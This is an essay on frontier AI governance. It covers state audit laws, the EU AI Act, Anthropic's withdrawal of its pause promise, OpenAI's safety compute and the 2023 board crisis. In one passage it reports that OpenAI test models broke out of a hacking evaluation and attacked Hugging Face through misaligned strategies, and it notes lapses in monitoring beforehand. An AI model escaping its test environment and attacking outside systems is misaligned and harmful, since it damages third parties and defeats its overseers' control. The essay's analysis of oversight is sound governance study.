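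Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law includes rules on access, record-keeping and publishing results. A CPA Practice Advisor column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complains that the state has ordered an audit by a profession that does not exist. That is a little too strong, given the early audits by METR and others, but there is no recognised profession with common qualifications and a body that can expel members.

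The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model. From 2 August 2026 it could also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to its requests.

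The EU has since finalised the Digital Omnibus, a package that defers parts of the AI Act, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Commission's original proposal delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring but did not change the date from which it could fine developers of general-purpose models, so its powers over frontier labs are probably in force.

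### What a stock market listing would add

Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for an initial public offering. A listing would subject the company to SEC oversight and to the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, which govern auditors and require executives to certify the company's reports. US law also forbids executives to mislead the auditor. None of this requires anyone to certify that a model is safe, but the executives' certification covers material untrue statements anywhere in the annual report. An executive who knowingly signed a report with a false account of safety testing could therefore face penalties if the falsehood mattered to investors.

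Investors who buy shares in an offering can also sue over a material misstatement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, investors must show intent or recklessness. Vague promises to take safety seriously would be as hard to challenge in these lawsuits as under California's law, because US courts often dismiss claims about such general statements. Shareholder lawsuits would therefore do little to hold companies accountable for the kind of language that earns a good score for tone.

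Duball quotes Anthropic's prospectus as warning of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from errors, misalignment or security exploits in its more autonomous products. Such warnings are useful to the public because a company has a legal reason to make them complete. They also protect Anthropic, because investors who have read them will find it harder to claim they were misled.

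Securities law compensates shareholders for their losses, but the people a model harms may own no shares and so have to sue under other laws. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack under a California computer fraud statute.

Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, were publicly traded long before they signed the accord. Yet Google DeepMind and Meta got lower grades than Anthropic in the summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The comparison is too small to prove much, but it doesn't suggest that being publicly traded makes a lab safer.

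### Financial auditing also began without standards

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The history of auditing gives that view some support. Congress required independent accountants to certify the accounts in new share offerings in 1933, but the American profession did not adopt general auditing standards until 1948. In between, a scandal broke at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had invented about $19 million of assets, mostly inventory and customers' debts. Its auditors had not counted the inventory or asked customers to confirm the debts. In 1939 the profession made both checks normal practice. If Congress had waited for settled standards, auditors might have taken much longer to learn which checks they needed.

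Auditors under the accord lack two things that accountants had in 1933. Accountants could test the records that bookkeeping already produced. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight of AI begins too late without records made at the time of each decision. Accountants could also be liable to investors for certifying false accounts, while an auditor under the accord has no comparable duty to the public.

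The failures that auditors learn from may also do far more harm this time. Brundage and colleagues point out that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only after a disaster. American drug makers, for example, did not need approval before selling a medicine until a toxic one had killed more than 100 people in 1937.

The six companies could narrow the gap without waiting for a new law. When they name their auditors, they could also publish who chose each firm, what else it sells them, which systems it may examine and when it will report. If they also disclosed each time they refused an auditor access, outsiders would learn something about tone that they can't learn from a safety framework.

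## Anthropic's pause promise and OpenAI's board under competitive pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, mainly because it did not expect its rivals to pause too. Its leaders may have been sincere both when they made the promise and when they dropped it. The difficulty is race pressure, the disadvantage a lab expects if it slows down for safety while its rivals do not. At OpenAI, leaders reportedly failed to deliver computing power they had promised for safety research, and put a release schedule ahead of staff warnings. One school of thought in industrial safety concludes that reporting lines and incentives matter more than leaders' attitudes. That is probably right about incentives, but formal powers are a weaker safeguard than they look. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 but had to take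 him back within five days.

### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), defined a series of "AI safety levels", each of which matched dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to pose a catastrophic risk.

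The promise to pause had a narrow exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the later versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened this exception considerably. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk openly and press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, not in the main text with the promise to pause.

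| Version | Pausing | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "We will pause training" until the required security is in place | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise; Anthropic will delay in two situations | Stricter safeguards are a recommendation to the whole industry |

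Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "cannot commit to following" the stricter safeguards "unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so this promise ends if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

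Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, in which several labs are closely matched and some are careless. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that.

Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but did not lower its existing safeguards. The promise was part of the reason SaferAI had given the company half marks for tone.

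### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old policy had become unworkable. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation that considers its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

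The policy's main argument is competitive. If one lab paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Williams and Freund report a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive upgrade or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Earnings targets give managers a similar incentive to misreport their results. A strict rule may therefore make a company's reports less honest if the company that applies the rule also measures whether it has been met.

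Anthropic lost some trust over the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think lab commitments are worthless. thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a report that admits high risk will not cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have. They also blame Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not have followed. They welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three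 to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

The case for honesty is good, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise in the first place. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and wrote then that their conduct was no excuse. The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to comply with it, at a reasonable cost. It dropped the promise before reaching the levels at which compliance would have become very expensive.

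Anthropic changed its rule publicly and for everyone, and published its reasons, whereas Enron's directors waived theirs for one man. An auditor would think much better of Anthropic's conduct, but leaders at both companies could set aside a rule when it became inconvenient.

### Why sincerity may not decide the outcome

A leader can care about safety and still not pause. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab's leader values the safety gained by pausing at 4 and expects to lose 10 in customers, staff and influence by pausing alone. If continuing is worth 0, pausing is worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the leader continues. A leader who cared more than twice as much about safety, and valued the gain at 9, would also continue, because pausing would still be worth −1.

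| Situation | Pause | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety valued at 4, rival carries on | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 |
| Safety valued at 9, rival carries on | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Safety valued at 4, penalty of 8 for not pausing | 4 − 10 = −6 | −8 |
| Safety valued at 4, rival also pauses | 4 − 2 = +2 | 0 |

With a penalty of 8 for not pausing, even the less committed leader would pause, because −6 is better than −8. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a licence, but it would have to be large compared with what the lab stands to lose. California's maximum fine of $1 million is very small by that measure.

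A rival's pause can also make pausing worthwhile. If it cuts the loss from 10 to 2, pausing is worth +2. Each lab would then rather pause if the other pauses and carry on if the other carries on, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is worth 4 − 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. For the leader who values safety at 9 instead of 4, *p* only has to be above 12.5%.

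Sincerity therefore matters more here than it did in the first two rows. It could not make a lab pause alone, but a sincere leader needs much less assurance that the other side will pause too. Tone at the top is useful here because credible public statements could supply that assurance. They work less well as the number of labs grows. With five rivals, each 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 59%. If a single holdout is enough to restore the full loss, the less committed leader would carry on.

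A promise is credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it or if others can check that it is being kept. Anthropic's remaining promise to match careful competitors is well structured because it offers restraint in return for theirs, but it depends on strong evidence about what every relevant competitor is doing. Outside auditors of the kind promised in the White House accord might eventually provide some of that evidence.

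The example generously takes the leader's estimates as given. A leader who wants to continue can easily convince themselves that they would lose 10 by pausing when they would really lose 3, and an outsider would struggle to prove them wrong. A leader who valued safety at more than 10 would also pause alone.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a promise that should be easier to check than a promise to pause, because it included a number. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control.

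Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Leike resigned that month, writing that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups.

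OpenAI could argue that the four years had not passed. The promise had no yearly schedule, so the company might have technically kept it by providing most of the chips near the end. It also had no outside check, so the public had to rely on former employees and anonymous sources.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

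The New York Times report on the earlier staff warnings is better evidence about tone at the top than the breach is. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the reporters' summary. Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the company, but the summary comes from Times reporters who had seen the messages.

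If the account is right, the executives showed what they were willing to tolerate for the sake of a release date. It's harder to say how unusual this was, because executives at a large lab probably receive many warnings, and newspapers report the ones that come true. An auditor would want to know how many other warnings these executives received and how often they delayed a test.

OpenAI was fairly open in its response. In August, it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which set out plans for security, monitoring and alignment (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend). A technical report and a separate report by METR accompanied it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI later acknowledged that it had first treated the attack mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the attack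 to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI dismissed safety team members involved in investigating the incident. Three former employees published a letter answering allegations about their dismissals, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. If OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns, that would be strong evidence of a bad tone at the top, but the dismissals alone don't prove that it did.

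### Hopkins's case for structure

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, would look first at whom the worried employees had to persuade. In *Organising for Safety: How Structure Creates Culture* (2019), Hopkins treats culture as the way people in an organisation habitually do things. A company that wants safer habits should therefore start by changing who reports to whom and what it rewards, rather than by campaigning to improve employees' values.

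One of his main examples is BP. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 in 2010. BP was highly decentralised, and its engineering and safety specialists answered to local managers who were also responsible for costs and production, so a specialist who objected was objecting to the boss. After 2010 BP created a central safety function with its own reporting line to the top and the authority to intervene in operations.

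On this view, OpenAI was wrong to leave the decision to executives who also wanted to release the models on time. Employees with the same worry could have gone to a safety officer who had no stake in the release date and could stop the test. The pause example also supports this view, since the penalty changed the decision without changing the leader's values.

Hopkins's evidence comes mostly from detailed studies of companies that had disasters. These studies are good at showing how a reporting line suppressed a warning, but less useful for judging how much a decentralised structure raised the risk, because the many decentralised companies that never have an explosion are rarely studied.

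### A board that could not make a dismissal last

In 2023, OpenAI's board was, on paper, close to what someone who relies on formal governance structures would want. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

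Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Many of them also stood to lose money because a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

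Enron's directors could have stopped Andrew Fastow's partnerships but approved them. OpenAI's directors used their power, but it was not enough because Microsoft had the money and computing power, and the employees could leave. The OpenAI case counts against relying on formal authority, but it supports Hopkins's argument about incentives, since employees whose wealth depends on a company's valuation are unlikely to side with a board that threatens it.

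However, it was not a clean test of safety against profit. The directors gave employees almost no explanation, and a better one might have won some of them over. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least part of the background.

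### Who can overrule OpenAI's leaders now

OpenAI's safety framework, whose latest revision recorded in SaferAI's study is from April 2025, gives the final decision on releasing a model to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, which OpenAI says is meant to keep the group from blocking a decision by delaying it. That is reasonable in an emergency, but the framework does not limit the power to emergencies. It therefore permits what auditors worry about, which is managers bypassing the controls.

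OpenAI's board can reverse the leaders' decision, and its position became somewhat stronger in October 2025, when the company reorganised its business under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release, and on safety and security matters the directors of the business must consider the mission rather than shareholders' financial interests. Under the agreements, state officials can object if the directors ignore these duties, which gives the directors some outside support.

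Stopping one model would probably be easier than removing Altman, because employees would lose less and have less reason to revolt. But the directors would need to learn of the danger in time, and much of what they know comes from the executives they are supposed to check. A delay would also be expensive if a rival was about to release a similar model.

### Leaders design the structures

Defenders of tone can reply that leaders create structures and decide whether to obey them. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI wrote the rule that lets those leaders act without the group. At BP, senior executives had to create the central safety function and then back it when it interfered with production. Campos and colleagues could therefore accept most of what Hopkins says and still hold that tone comes first.

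This is right about where structures come from, but it means that tone is easier to judge by the structures leaders build than by what they say. In the pause example, a sincere leader whose lab would lose too much by pausing alone could still lobby for the penalty of 8, which would apply to that lab as well as its rivals. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They also suggest promises it could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

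Anthropic has given some power to an external body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but if their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating, the board and the trust must both approve. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. However, version 3.0 of the policy only requires the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the board could take these powers back without the trust's consent.
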